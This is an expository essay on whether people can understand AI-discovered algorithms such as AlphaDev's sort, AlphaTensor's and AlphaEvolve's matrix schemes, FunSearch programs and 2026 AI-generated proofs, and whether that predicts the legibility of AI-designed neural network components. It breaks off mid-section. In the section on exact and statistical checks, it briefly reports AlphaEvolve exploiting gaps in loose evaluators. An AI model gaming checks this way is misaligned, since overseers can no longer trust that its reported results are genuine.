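# Does the legibility of small AI-discovered algorithms predict the legibility of AI-designed neural network components?

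## What would it mean to find a machine-made design legible?

Automated algorithm discovery uses computer search to find procedures that no person has written. A search system proposes candidate programs, tests them and builds on the better ones. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system from the AI laboratory DeepMind that found faster ways to sort very short lists. Engineers could follow the result well enough to translate it into C++ and add it to a standard programming library.

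Engineers can use the same kind of search to design parts of neural networks, the technology behind most current AI. People could follow AlphaDev's sorting routine. Should they also expect to follow an AI-designed network layer?

A discovered algorithm is a procedure produced by an automated search, such as a sorting routine. A neural component is a part of a neural network or of its training, and an architecture is the full arrangement of components before any learning. The word "follow" is harder to define and covers at least three achievements.

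### Readable, predictable, explained

"Legible" here covers three properties of a design. A design is readable if a competent person can follow what each step does. It is predictable if that person can tell from the design how it will behave and what a change to it would do. It is explained if people know why it does better than its alternatives and when it would stop doing so.

An invented example shows how they come apart. A warehouse stores boxes on shelves. When a box arrives, a program scores every shelf that has room and puts the box on the shelf with the highest score. Suppose a search has produced this formula, in which *g* is the gap in centimetres that would remain on the shelf:

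score = (*g* − 7)²

Anyone who remembers school algebra can read the rule, which subtracts 7 from the gap and squares the result. They can also predict what it will do. A gap of 0 scores 49, a gap of 7 scores 0 and a gap of 20 scores 169, so boxes go where they leave either a wide gap or almost none. Changing the 7 to a 10 gives gaps of 0 and 20 the same score of 100, which moves tight fits up the ranking.

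None of this explains why the rule should waste less space than the obvious one of always choosing the tightest fit. Someone who checks the delivery records might find that boxes narrower than 12 centimetres seldom arrive. A middling gap of 7 centimetres will then usually stay empty, while a gap of 20 can take another box. That would explain why the rule works, and also when it would stop working so well. If the warehouse starts to take 6-centimetre boxes, the middling gaps become useful and the rule's advantage shrinks or disappears.

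Now suppose the search runs on and returns a version that does slightly better in tests:

score = (*g* − 7)² + 40 sin(*g* × *n*)

Here *n* is the number of boxes already on the shelf, and the angle is in radians. The formula is still readable, because each step is ordinary arithmetic or a textbook function. But a shelf with a 10-centimetre gap now scores about 45 if it holds nine boxes, −11 if it holds ten and 7 if it holds eleven. Nobody could name the winning shelf without a calculator, or say how changing the 40 to 30 would affect a day's storage. It is also unclear whether the sine term helps for a reason or just happened to suit the boxes in the test.

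*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured this kind of prediction by the share of multiple-choice questions people answered correctly about a formula's output and about its behaviour as one variable moved through an interval. *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) defines a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Efficiency matters in that definition because a user with a calculator and enough patience could predict the sine formula's output correctly every time.

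Kim and colleagues tried out the definition in a pilot study in which people assigned a new image to one of six animal groups. Participants got 87.5% right when they had typical and untypical examples of each group, and 56% when they had the raw collection of images. Jitkrittum (2017), in a journal-club presentation of *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, listed the number of subjects, three or four, among his questions about the work, so the percentages are weak evidence. The definition is still useful because it makes legibility testable, but it covers predictability and not explanation.

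*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), from the same year, instead splits transparency into three properties. Simulatability means that a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure, such as whether it provably converges to a single solution. The first two are close to "readable" but also involve some prediction, and the third supplies part of what an explanation needs. None of the three covers why one design beats another, which is the most important question when a search has picked the winner from thousands of candidates.

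More broadly, Lipton demanded that anyone making a claim about interpretability define it first. The field has not agreed on a definition since. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three properties and calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

### How a search writes a program

Many discovered algorithms come from evolutionary program search, a loop in which a language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores them, and the model starts the next round from the best ones. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presents a simple version called FunSearch.

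A person first writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns a score, and a seed program, which can be as trivial as a function that always returns the same number. Often the person also writes a fixed skeleton and leaves only the critical function open to change. The system then picks two earlier programs, favoring high scorers, and puts them into a prompt in order of score. The language model writes a new program to continue the series, and the evaluator runs it. If the program crashes, takes too long or gives invalid output, the system discards it; otherwise, the system stores it in a database with its score. The loop then repeats. FunSearch needed about a million generated programs to reach its results.

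A search that always copies its current best program soon gets stuck, so FunSearch keeps several separate populations, or islands. Every four hours it wipes out the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those from the best program on a surviving island. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), keeps the same loop but uses stronger language models, edits whole files and can take hours to evaluate a candidate.

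Among programs with equal scores, FunSearch picks shorter ones more often. Its language model has also learned from human code, so it tends to write code that looks human. Romera-Paredes and colleagues credit both for the readability of their results. AlphaEvolve's users can also have a language model grade candidates for simplicity, with the grade counting towards selection. So when a discovered program is readable, some of that comes from the way people set up the search as well as from the problem, and programs from a search with other settings may not be as readable.

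AlphaDev instead used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which moves to make. Mankowitz and colleagues set up program writing as a single-player game. Each move adds one low-level processor instruction, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it runs. A neural network takes the unfinished program and the contents of memory as input and guides a search through possible next moves. The finished games are then used to train the network. No language model is involved to supply human habits of style. The experience gathered by the search is stored in the network's weights, which leaves only the final program to read, whereas evolutionary program search keeps much of its experience in a database of readable programs.

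### The design, the weights and the behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. A unit, or neuron, is usually defined as a function that multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function (Stein and Raidl, 2026, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*). A common activation function leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The units in a layer work side by side and pass their outputs to the next layer. An attention layer instead calculates, for each word in a text, how much every other word should count, then blends the information from those words in that proportion. Attention is the core of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

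The weights start out random. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and a learning algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights to reduce this loss on the training data. The random seed is the number that determines the random choices, including the starting weights. Training the same architecture on the same data with another seed produces different final weights and usually a slightly different test score. Stein and Raidl compare such sensitivity to a ball on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny push decides which side it rolls down.

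A person who wants to understand a network could mean its design (the code or formula that defines its components), the weights learned in training, or the behaviour of the finished model on the inputs it meets. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) sharply distinguishes the first two. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt they understood how these weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

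Their reason is that a trained network may have no short description. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without ever losing, but nobody has found a comparably short set for Go. A network that recognises objects has to hold many facts about a complicated world, and these make up most of the information in its weights. The argument offers some hope for the legibility of AI-designed components, because the AI writes the code, which is short compared with the weights.

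Others are less confident that people understand even the short part. Lipton wrote that researchers do not understand how the learning procedures for deep networks work and cannot guarantee in advance that they will succeed on a new problem. Stein and Raidl list training phenomena that surprised researchers who had full access to everything, and they suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible. The two sides disagree less than it seems. Lillicrap and Kording are right if they mean that the code is readable, and their claim that it lets people make useful predictions is true up to a point. Lipton, Stein and Raidl object that people are still far from predicting in detail what the networks will do, and further from explaining it.

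A small illustration in the AlphaEvolve paper shows that an edit can be easy to read even when its effect is hard to predict. A language model receives the code of an image classifier with 86.2% accuracy and proposes using six blocks of layers instead of three and switching to a close variant of the rule that updates the weights. It also gives a sensible rationale about capacity and overfitting. An engineer can read both edits in a minute, but somebody has to train the network to learn whether they raise accuracy.

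### Four differences that could break the inference

The discovered algorithms that people have understood best differ from neural components in four ways, any of which might prevent the legibility of the algorithms from predicting that of the components.

Size is the most obvious factor in legibility. Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch evolves functions of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve evolves programs of up to several hundred. But size does not cleanly separate algorithms from neural components, since a new activation function can fit on one line and an architecture may fill many pages. Lipton similarly argued that a deep enough decision tree, a supposedly transparent model, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. If only size mattered, a one-line neural component should be as legible as a one-line sorting trick.

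The tests also differ, since some are exact checks and others are statistical scores. An exact check determines whether a result is correct for every input. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication schemes are checked exactly, because the evaluator rounds their entries to whole or half numbers and the algebra then either holds or fails. A statistical score, such as test accuracy, is measured on samples and varies with the data and the random seed. The same program can be tested both ways. Mankowitz and colleagues tried their three-element routine on every possible ordering of three items, but measured its speed by timing it repeatedly on many machines and reported the result with a confidence interval.

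An exact check confirms that there is a fact to explain, but a statistical score may not, because the top scorer among thousands of candidates has probably had some luck. An explanation of its advantage could then be an explanation of noise. Loose checks create a worse problem, because a search can exploit their gaps. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and saw it do this, for instance where a condition that should hold everywhere was tested only at certain points.

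A sorting routine's code fully specifies what it computes, but a network layer's code may also multiply the input by learned weights, which are numbers set during training. A person can follow every line of such a layer and still know little about what it will compute. Even a full explanation of the design would differ from that of a sorting routine, because it would explain why the arrangement tends to learn well. The evidence for that tendency would again be statistical.

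Finally, a sorting routine does its job alone, while a neural component works among many others. Parts of an algorithm also depend on each other, but that dependence can be easy to state. One of AlphaDev's savings, for example, is correct only because an earlier step has already put two of the values in order. In a network, training adjusts all the weights together to lower a single loss, so a new activation function in one layer can change what every other layer learns. Lipton describes a similar effect in a far simpler model, a linear model of flu risk, where the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. Engineers usually probe such dependence with an ablation, in which they remove one part and measure what changes, but the result may differ if the other parts are different.

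## How well do people understand discovered algorithms that can be checked exactly?

### A sort with one instruction fewer

AlphaDev's three-element sort is the easiest discovered algorithm to understand. Call the numbers A, B and C, and suppose they are all different. A first comparison puts B and C in order, so from then on B ≤ C. The remaining instructions have to deliver three outputs:

- smallest = min(A, B, C)
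- middle = max(min(A, C), B)
- largest = max(A, C)

A processor keeps the numbers it is working on in slots called registers. The usual program compares A with C and stores the smaller, min(A, C), in a spare register. It then copies min(A, C) into the register for the smallest output, which held A until then. Finally, it compares min(A, C) with B and, if B is smaller, overwrites the copy with B.

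AlphaDev's program leaves out the copying instruction, so the output register still holds A at the last comparison and ends up with A or B, never C. The program therefore calculates min(A, B) instead of min(A, B, C). If B is smaller than min(A, C), then B is the smallest number and the program writes it into the register. Otherwise, min(A, C) is the smallest, and because C is larger than B, it must be A, which is already in the register.

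The same reasoning shows what happens without the first comparison. If A = 5, B = 4 and C = 1, the condition B ≤ C fails. The smaller of A and C is 1, so B does not overwrite the 5 in the register. The program returns 5, 4, 5, losing the 1.

So the routine is readable, predictable and explained. Predicting a sorting program's output is trivial, because it is always the sorted list. Predicting what a change to the program would do is harder, but here it takes only a few lines of reasoning.

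The saving reduced the program from 18 instructions to 17. Mankowitz and colleagues also found no shorter correct program in a brute-force search lasting more than three days. Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack later showed, in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2025), that a well-organised exhaustive search without machine learning finds equally short programs far more quickly. People can therefore learn something about sorting three numbers from the saving, whichever system finds it.

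### Tables that are correct for no visible reason

Matrix multiplication is a less comfortable case. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry in the product of two 2×2 matrices is a sum of two products, for example c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The four entries take eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to manage with seven, by multiplying sums of entries and recombining the results. Two of his seven products are

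m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

and c₁₂ is simply m₃ + m₅. Anyone can check this by multiplying out the brackets: the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, and what remains is the right answer.

A matrix multiplication scheme can be written as a table with one row for each multiplication. The row lists how much each entry of the two input matrices contributes to the product, and how much the product contributes to each entry of the result. Strassen's table for 2×2 matrices has 7 rows of 12 numbers, and it is correct exactly when those numbers satisfy 64 equations.

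*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog et al., 2022) introduced AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that searched for these tables by playing a game in which every move adds a row. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, it found a table with 47 rows, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice. The table contains 47 × 48 = 2,256 coefficients, and a computer can check all 4,096 equations instantly.

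A patient person could do the same by hand and still not know why 47 rows are enough. *The Art of Being Difficult* (Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues, 2026) counts AlphaTensor among the methods that often give results without the structural insight people need to generalise them.

An episode from the same month shows how little people could learn by looking at the tables. For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor had reduced the number of multiplications from 98 to 96. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer rewrote that scheme step by step into other correct schemes until they could remove a row, leaving 95. Nobody had been able to tell from looking at the 96-row table that it was so close to a shorter one.

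AlphaEvolve continued this line of work in 2025 with a scheme that uses 48 multiplications to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers built with the square root of −1). Novikov and colleagues describe it as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. The language models evolved a search program, and that program found the scheme.

Novikov and colleagues suspect that this indirect route suits problems whose solutions have little symmetry. For highly symmetric solutions, they expect that evolving a short program to construct the object directly works better. If they are right, search programs will tend to produce objects that are hard to summarise. The search program itself may still be readable, much as a neural network's code can be readable when its learned weights are not.

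Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic (2025) transformed the 48-row table into a scheme that needs no complex numbers and works in any number system that allows division by two. They didn't first need to explain why the table exists, because they used general symmetries of matrix multiplication that turn any correct scheme into other correct schemes.

### Programs that people turned into mathematics

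A reader can learn more from FunSearch's best-known result, which concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, and no larger one exists. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

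The program that FunSearch evolved assigns a priority to each vector. A fixed skeleton then adds the vectors in order of priority and skips any that would complete a forbidden triple. The resulting set has 512 vectors and is easy to check. Because the evolved part was a short function, Romera-Paredes and colleagues could also read how it ranked the vectors and work out an explicit construction that builds the 512 vectors without any search.

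The team learned even more from a related program that built an admissible set, an ingredient for cap sets in very high dimensions. The code treated the set's twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and the team noticed that the set stays the same when the coordinates rotate within any group. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which left far fewer candidates and let them go up to 24 dimensions. The lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets rose from 2.2180 before FunSearch to 2.2202.

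This is good evidence of predictability, since people found a pattern in one program and used it successfully in a larger case. They can only partly explain the result, because the symmetry makes large sets easier to find but does not show why the largest ones should have it. The best upper bound on the growth rate, about 2.756, is also still far above the rate that known constructions achieve.

AlphaEvolve's hypercube program got a fuller explanation. Williamson (2026) describes how it came about in *AI and humanity's long conversation*. The problem concerns a network of all the orderings of *n* objects, where two orderings are linked if swapping two objects turns one into the other. The question is how large a hypercube this network contains. A square is a hypercube of dimension 2, and an ordinary cube has dimension 3. An easy way to get a hypercube of dimension about *n*/2 is to pair up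 the objects and decide separately for each pair whether to swap it.

Williamson and his colleagues scored programs by the size of the hypercubes they produced for *n* from 10 to 50. FunSearch found larger hypercubes than the researchers expected. AlphaEvolve then found a program overnight that did much better and seemed to work for every *n*, but nobody understood why.

The mathematicians spent several days "decompiling" the program, as Williamson calls it, into something with human meaning. They ended up with a natural construction whose dimension grows like *n* log *n*, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. The evaluator had checked only sizes 10 to 50, so people needed the explanation to know that the method works for every size.

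Williamson adds that AlphaEvolve does not do as well on many other problems. Nikoleit and colleagues found a similar spread within their runs of FunSearch, which looked for inputs on which well-known shortcut algorithms perform badly. Some of the evolved programs had a structure they could interpret, while others relied on hard-coded constants and offered little insight. So the team picked promising programs, deleted any code they could remove without lowering the score, simplified the rest and tried to prove results about it.

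One of their cases is small enough to explain completely. An algorithm called Best-Fit puts each arriving item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch was used to look for lists of items on which Best-Fit does badly when the items arrive in random order. It found a list of fourteen items, mostly of size 0.08 and 0.114, on which Best-Fit needed about 1.497 times as many bins as necessary. The researchers simplified this list to six items of size 1/6 and seven items of size 1/7.

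It is now clear why Best-Fit usually needs a third bin. Two bins are enough, since each kind of item fills one bin exactly. But Best-Fit nearly always puts both kinds into the same bin, and no mixture of sixths and sevenths fills a bin exactly, so a third bin is needed. Best-Fit uses only two bins if all six larger items, or at least six of the seven smaller ones, arrive before any item of the other kind. (Six smaller items are enough because they leave no room in their bin for a larger one.) The chance of either happening is about 1 in 215. As the items become smaller and more numerous, the chance shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 1.5, up from the previous record of 1.3.

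On the other three problems, human editing improved the results more. For a puzzle about placing fuel canisters around a circular road, it raised FunSearch's ratio from 3.05 to 4.65. People could make these gains because they understood enough of the program to know which parts to extend.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This exponent is the smallest power for which multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes about *n*^ω operations. The schoolbook method gives 3, Strassen's gives 2.81, and decades of refinement had lowered the figure to about 2.371.

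The argument was short but not easy to learn from. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of new techniques in OpenAI's October release, it fills 13 pages and is non-constructive, meaning it proves that fast methods exist without giving one.

People then rewrote the proof very quickly. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 9 November 2026) lists seven other papers that simplified or extended it. Its own version of the proof shows where the number 9/4 comes from.

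It starts with polynomials. Multiplying a polynomial with *a* coefficients by one with *b* coefficients is cheap, because it takes only about *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications of numbers. Write V(*a*, *b*) for a measure of how much matrix multiplication one can extract from this operation. Doğan and colleagues prove that V is symmetric in *a* and *b* and has two further properties:

- Each extra coefficient adds no more to V than the one before it.
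- V(*a*, 4*a* − 1) is at least 3V(*a*, *a*), because one long multiplication can do the work of three short ones.

Lengthening the second polynomial from *a* to about 4*a* therefore adds at least 2V(*a*, *a*) over roughly 3*a* steps. The first step adds the most, so it adds at least the average, (2/3)V(*a*, *a*)/*a*. By symmetry, the same holds for the first polynomial. Lengthening both by one coefficient then raises V by a fraction of at least about (4/3)/*a*, so V grows at least roughly as fast as *a*^(4/3).

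Because the operation takes little computation, V(*a*, *a*) is at most (2*a* − 1)^(3/ω). For large *a*, both bounds can hold only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, so ω ≤ 9/4.

The new proof succeeded where earlier methods stalled because it better handles blocks of a calculation that share an input. *What the Machine Invented* explains that the older techniques keep at most one block for each shared variable and discard the others, while the new proof keeps all the blocks and loses only a factor of 5. Doğan and colleagues isolated this step as a single inequality and applied it to a small example that Strassen had studied in 1987. That alone gives ω < 2.3212, better than every bound from the older line of work, so the shared-input step must be responsible for much of the progress.

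People also know the method's limits. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) lists the ingredients of the proof and the rules for combining them, and proves that no combination gives an exponent below 9/4.

*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) both supplied the missing algorithm. Pass's main trick is close to school algebra. To multiply one polynomial A by many others, P₁, P₂, P₃, …, Pass multiplies A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, …, where z is the polynomials' variable. When the results are suitably shifted and added, the middle terms cancel, leaving only AP₁ and the product of A with the last polynomial. These two are far enough apart to read off separately, and the other products can then be worked out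 one by one.

This already saves one multiplication. The cancellation also leaves a gap between the two remaining products, and part of another product fits there. In total, *c* multiplications yield *c* + 2 results. The algorithm Pass builds from this has no practical use because it is only an improvement for extremely large matrices.

The bound counts as explained under the definitions used here, because people can say why the new method beats its predecessors and what its limits are. It took them less than six weeks to work this out.

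On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof of the matching lower bound, which shows that no algorithm can beat 9/4 and so makes ω exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. A faster algorithm could be used repeatedly to compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, but a separate result in the same release shows that such networks cannot be compressed that far.

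The formal version, written for the proof checker Lean, has 592 modules. Go Check Yourself rebuilt them and ran 95,910 declarations through two independent checking programs, which accepted all of them (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

People have been slower to understand the new proofs than to check them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians found a second major result in the paper that OpenAI had not noticed, about the size of circuits that test a list for repeats. In a post of 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts the proofs as correct but expects that understanding them may take years (Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). It is too early to call the lower bound illegible, though, because it was less than two weeks old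 in early December. Amanov and colleagues' exposition of the upper bound is dated 22 October, more than two weeks after OpenAI released that proof.

### A cheaper way to connect a network

The minimum spanning tree problem is to connect every point in a network using links with the smallest total weight. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, solves a version that had been open for decades. It gives a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network.

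*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the three credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Nobody can safely simplify an algorithm without knowing which of its parts are necessary, so the published version is evidence that at least three people can follow it. It doesn't show how readable the model's own version was.

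Other results from that autumn suggest that the first version can be very hard to read. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz comments on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem she had worked on for years. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI, so she asked one to collect the claims she needed from different parts of the text. Readers who work this way may understand a result sooner, so their effort is a less reliable measure of how legible the original was.

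### Size and the work of explanation

| Result | Size | What people did with it | How far they understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev's three-element sort | 17 instructions | Reasoned through two cases | Readable, predictable, explained |
| AlphaTensor's 4×4 scheme modulo 2 | 2,256 coefficients | Checked it | Readable |
| FunSearch's cap set programs | Short functions | Read off a construction and a symmetry | Readable, largely predictable, partly explained |
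| AlphaEvolve's 4×4 complex scheme | 2,304 coefficients | Converted it to other number systems | Readable |
| AlphaEvolve's hypercube program | One Python program | Several days of "decompiling" | Explained |
| Upper bound of 9/4 | 13 pages | Eight papers in under six weeks | Explained |
| Lower bound of 9/4 | 111 pages and 592 Lean modules | Machine checks and an outline | Not yet explained |
| Spanning tree algorithm | One research paper | Three authors simplified it | Readable in its edited form |

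The discoveries have grown from FunSearch's short functions to AlphaEvolve's programs of several hundred lines, and the 2026 proofs are larger still. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language models, where FunSearch needed millions. Better models thus produce larger programs in fewer attempts.

Size is a poor guide to which results people have explained. Nobody has managed to explain the coefficient tables, which fit on a few pages, but people explained the much more sophisticated 13-page proof within weeks. Whether people can find a shorter description of the result seems to matter more. They reduced the bin-packing example to "sixths and sevenths" and the hypercube program to a natural construction. Nobody has found a comparable summary of the 48-row table, and there may not be one.

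How well people understand a result also depends on how much attention experts give it. The matrix exponent is among the most famous quantities in computer science, and eight groups wrote about the new bound almost at once. Aaronson counts 372 major results in OpenAI's release of 6 October alone, and few of them are likely to get that many expert readers.

### What an exact check contributes

An exact check can succeed even if nobody understands why the result is correct. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult handwritten proof as a new graduate student in 1985, until he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, but he had none.

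Williamson describes the same gap between proof and understanding on a larger scale. For centuries mathematicians could treat a proof as a sign of understanding, because they rarely had one without the other. For the past fifty years, computers have been producing proofs without that understanding. His example is a result on Pythagorean triples whose computer-generated proof takes up 200 terabytes.

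But before anyone looks for the reason an algorithm works, the check does establish that the result is correct and, where the measure is also exact, that it is better than what came before. A scheme with 48 multiplications has one fewer than a scheme with 49 on any computer and with any random seed. AlphaDev's saving of one instruction is equally certain, although the resulting gain in speed has to be measured.

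Exact checking also makes these algorithms easier to explain. A person who suspects that part of a construction is unnecessary can remove it and run the check again. If the smaller version passes, the part was not needed, and the result cannot be due to a lucky test. Kauers and Moosbauer relied on this when they rewrote AlphaTensor's scheme, since every intermediate version had to be exactly correct.

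## Do short programs stay legible when only a benchmark score judges them?

Some discovered algorithms are about as short as AlphaDev's sort but have no exact check. A search chose them for their average performance on a set of test problems. They help to separate two of the differences between algorithms and neural components, size and method of evaluation, because they are small but judged by a statistical score instead of a proof.

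### Packing items as they arrive

The best-studied case is online bin packing. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to look for packing rules in the same work that produced the cap set. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before anyone knows what will arrive next. All the bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible.

As in the warehouse example, a priority function scores every bin with enough room for the item, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. An empty bin is always available. Best-fit gives the highest score to the fullest of these bins, worst-fit to the emptiest, and first-fit to the earliest.

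FunSearch started from the best-fit rule and evolved only the priority function. The evaluator packed a set of training lists and counted the bins each rule used. In one family of lists, the bins held 150 units and the item sizes were whole numbers between 20 and 100, all equally likely. In another, the bins held 100 units and the item sizes followed a Weibull distribution, here a roughly bell-shaped curve centred near 40. Anyone can check that a packing is valid, but whether one rule beats another depends on which items arrive.

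Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tested that claim by analyzing how the packing rules work.

### A long list of conditions that reduces to two numbers

Their easiest case is c12, the rule for items between 20 and 100. It looks only at the gap that would remain in a bin after the item goes in:

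| Gap left in the bin | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin always leaves a gap of at least 50, so it always scores 0.99. A bin that would be left with a gap of 8 to 21 scores less, so the rule never picks it. Most of the conditions in the code make no difference. Herrmann and Pallez reduce the rule to two thresholds. The item goes into the tightest bin if the gap would be 7 or less, and otherwise into the first bin that would have a gap of more than 21.

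Four items are enough to show the effect:

| Item | Best-fit | c12 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Opens bin 1, leaving 70 | Opens bin 1, leaving 70 |
| 55 | Bin 1, leaving 15 | Opens bin 2, leaving 95 |
| 70 | Opens bin 2, leaving 80 | Bin 1, leaving 0 |
| 95 | Opens bin 3, leaving 55 | Bin 2, leaving 0 |

Best-fit wastes the 15 units left in its first bin because no item is smaller than 20. The c12 rule avoids such gaps by opening a new bin early, but it depends on later items to fill that bin. If the list had ended after the second item, c12 would have used two bins where best-fit used one.

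Herrmann and Pallez found the same pattern in their experiments. On lists of 500 items, c12 needed on average 2.0% fewer bins than best-fit, but it did worse on lists of fewer than about 90 items. Their two-threshold version used the same number of bins as c12 on 68.8% of the lists and differed by one bin on the rest.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described the general strategy of packing tightly or leaving plenty of room. So c12 is readable and predictable, and people can largely explain it. Even the 21 makes sense, because a gap of 21 can only take an item of size 20 or 21, which are 2 of the 81 possible sizes, and will usually stay empty.

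### A formula that had to be studied from outside

FunSearch's rule for the Weibull lists, c14, is shorter than c12 but much harder to understand. For an item of size *s* and a bin with *b* units free, it first calculates

*f* = (*b* − 100)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³

It then makes this number negative for every bin that the item would not fill exactly, so only an exact fit gets a positive score. A patient reader can still work out what the rule does up to this point. Among the other bins, *f* nearly always shrinks as the free space grows, so the emptiest bin has the least negative score. If the rule stopped here, it would use an exact fit if there is one and otherwise open a new bin.

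The last step subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. For an item of size 50, a bin with 80 units free scores about 31 if the previous bin has 55 units free, but about −6 if the previous bin has 95. Like the warehouse formula with the sine term, c14 uses only ordinary arithmetic, yet nobody can tell from reading it where an item will go.

Herrmann and Pallez say that they could get no further by reading the code. They ran c14 alongside worst-fit on 50,000 items and compared their decisions one by one. When neither rule opened a new bin, both mostly chose the same existing bin. But c14 often opened a new bin when worst-fit would have left a gap of less than about 20. This suggested that c14 can be summarized as a rule that uses an exact fit if there is one, otherwise uses the emptiest bin that would keep more than about 20 units free, and opens a new bin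 if neither exists.

c14 seems to rely on much the same principle as c12, with an effective threshold of about 21 that appears nowhere in its code. Herrmann and Pallez needed several rounds of experiments to reach this summary, which still differs noticeably from what c14 does. They compare the work to studying a black box.

They also examined a rule from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a later search system that evolves a description in words along with each program. If *g* is the gap left in the bin, its score for the Weibull lists is, apart from a constant that all bins share,

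*b* / ((e^*g* + 0.7) × e^*g*) + (*s*/*b*)√*g*, plus 0.5 if *b* is more than 4*s*

This depends only on the item and the bin, so it is easier to follow than c14. For an item of size 50, a gap of 0 scores 29.4, a gap of 1 scores 6.5 and a gap of 3 scores 1.8. The score then rises to 2.6 for a gap of 10 and 3.5 for an empty bin. Anyone with a calculator can therefore see the familiar preference for either a very tight fit or a lot of room. The extra 0.5 for small items is harder to explain.

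Herrmann and Pallez conclude that someone looking at the code for the c14 or EoH rule could not have predicted that it would beat best-fit. Their definition of interpretability, taken from Kim and colleagues, only requires that users can predict a method's results. Predicting that a rule will beat its rivals is harder and closer to explaining it. The c14 rule fails both tests, while EoH's rule mainly fails the test of predicting that it will beat its rivals.

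### Simpler rules that do slightly better

Herrmann and Pallez then wrote their own rules with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. An item goes into the tightest bin if that would leave a gap of at most *a*. Otherwise, a standard method such as first-fit or worst-fit selects a bin that would keep at least about *b* units free. If there is no such bin, the item starts a new one.

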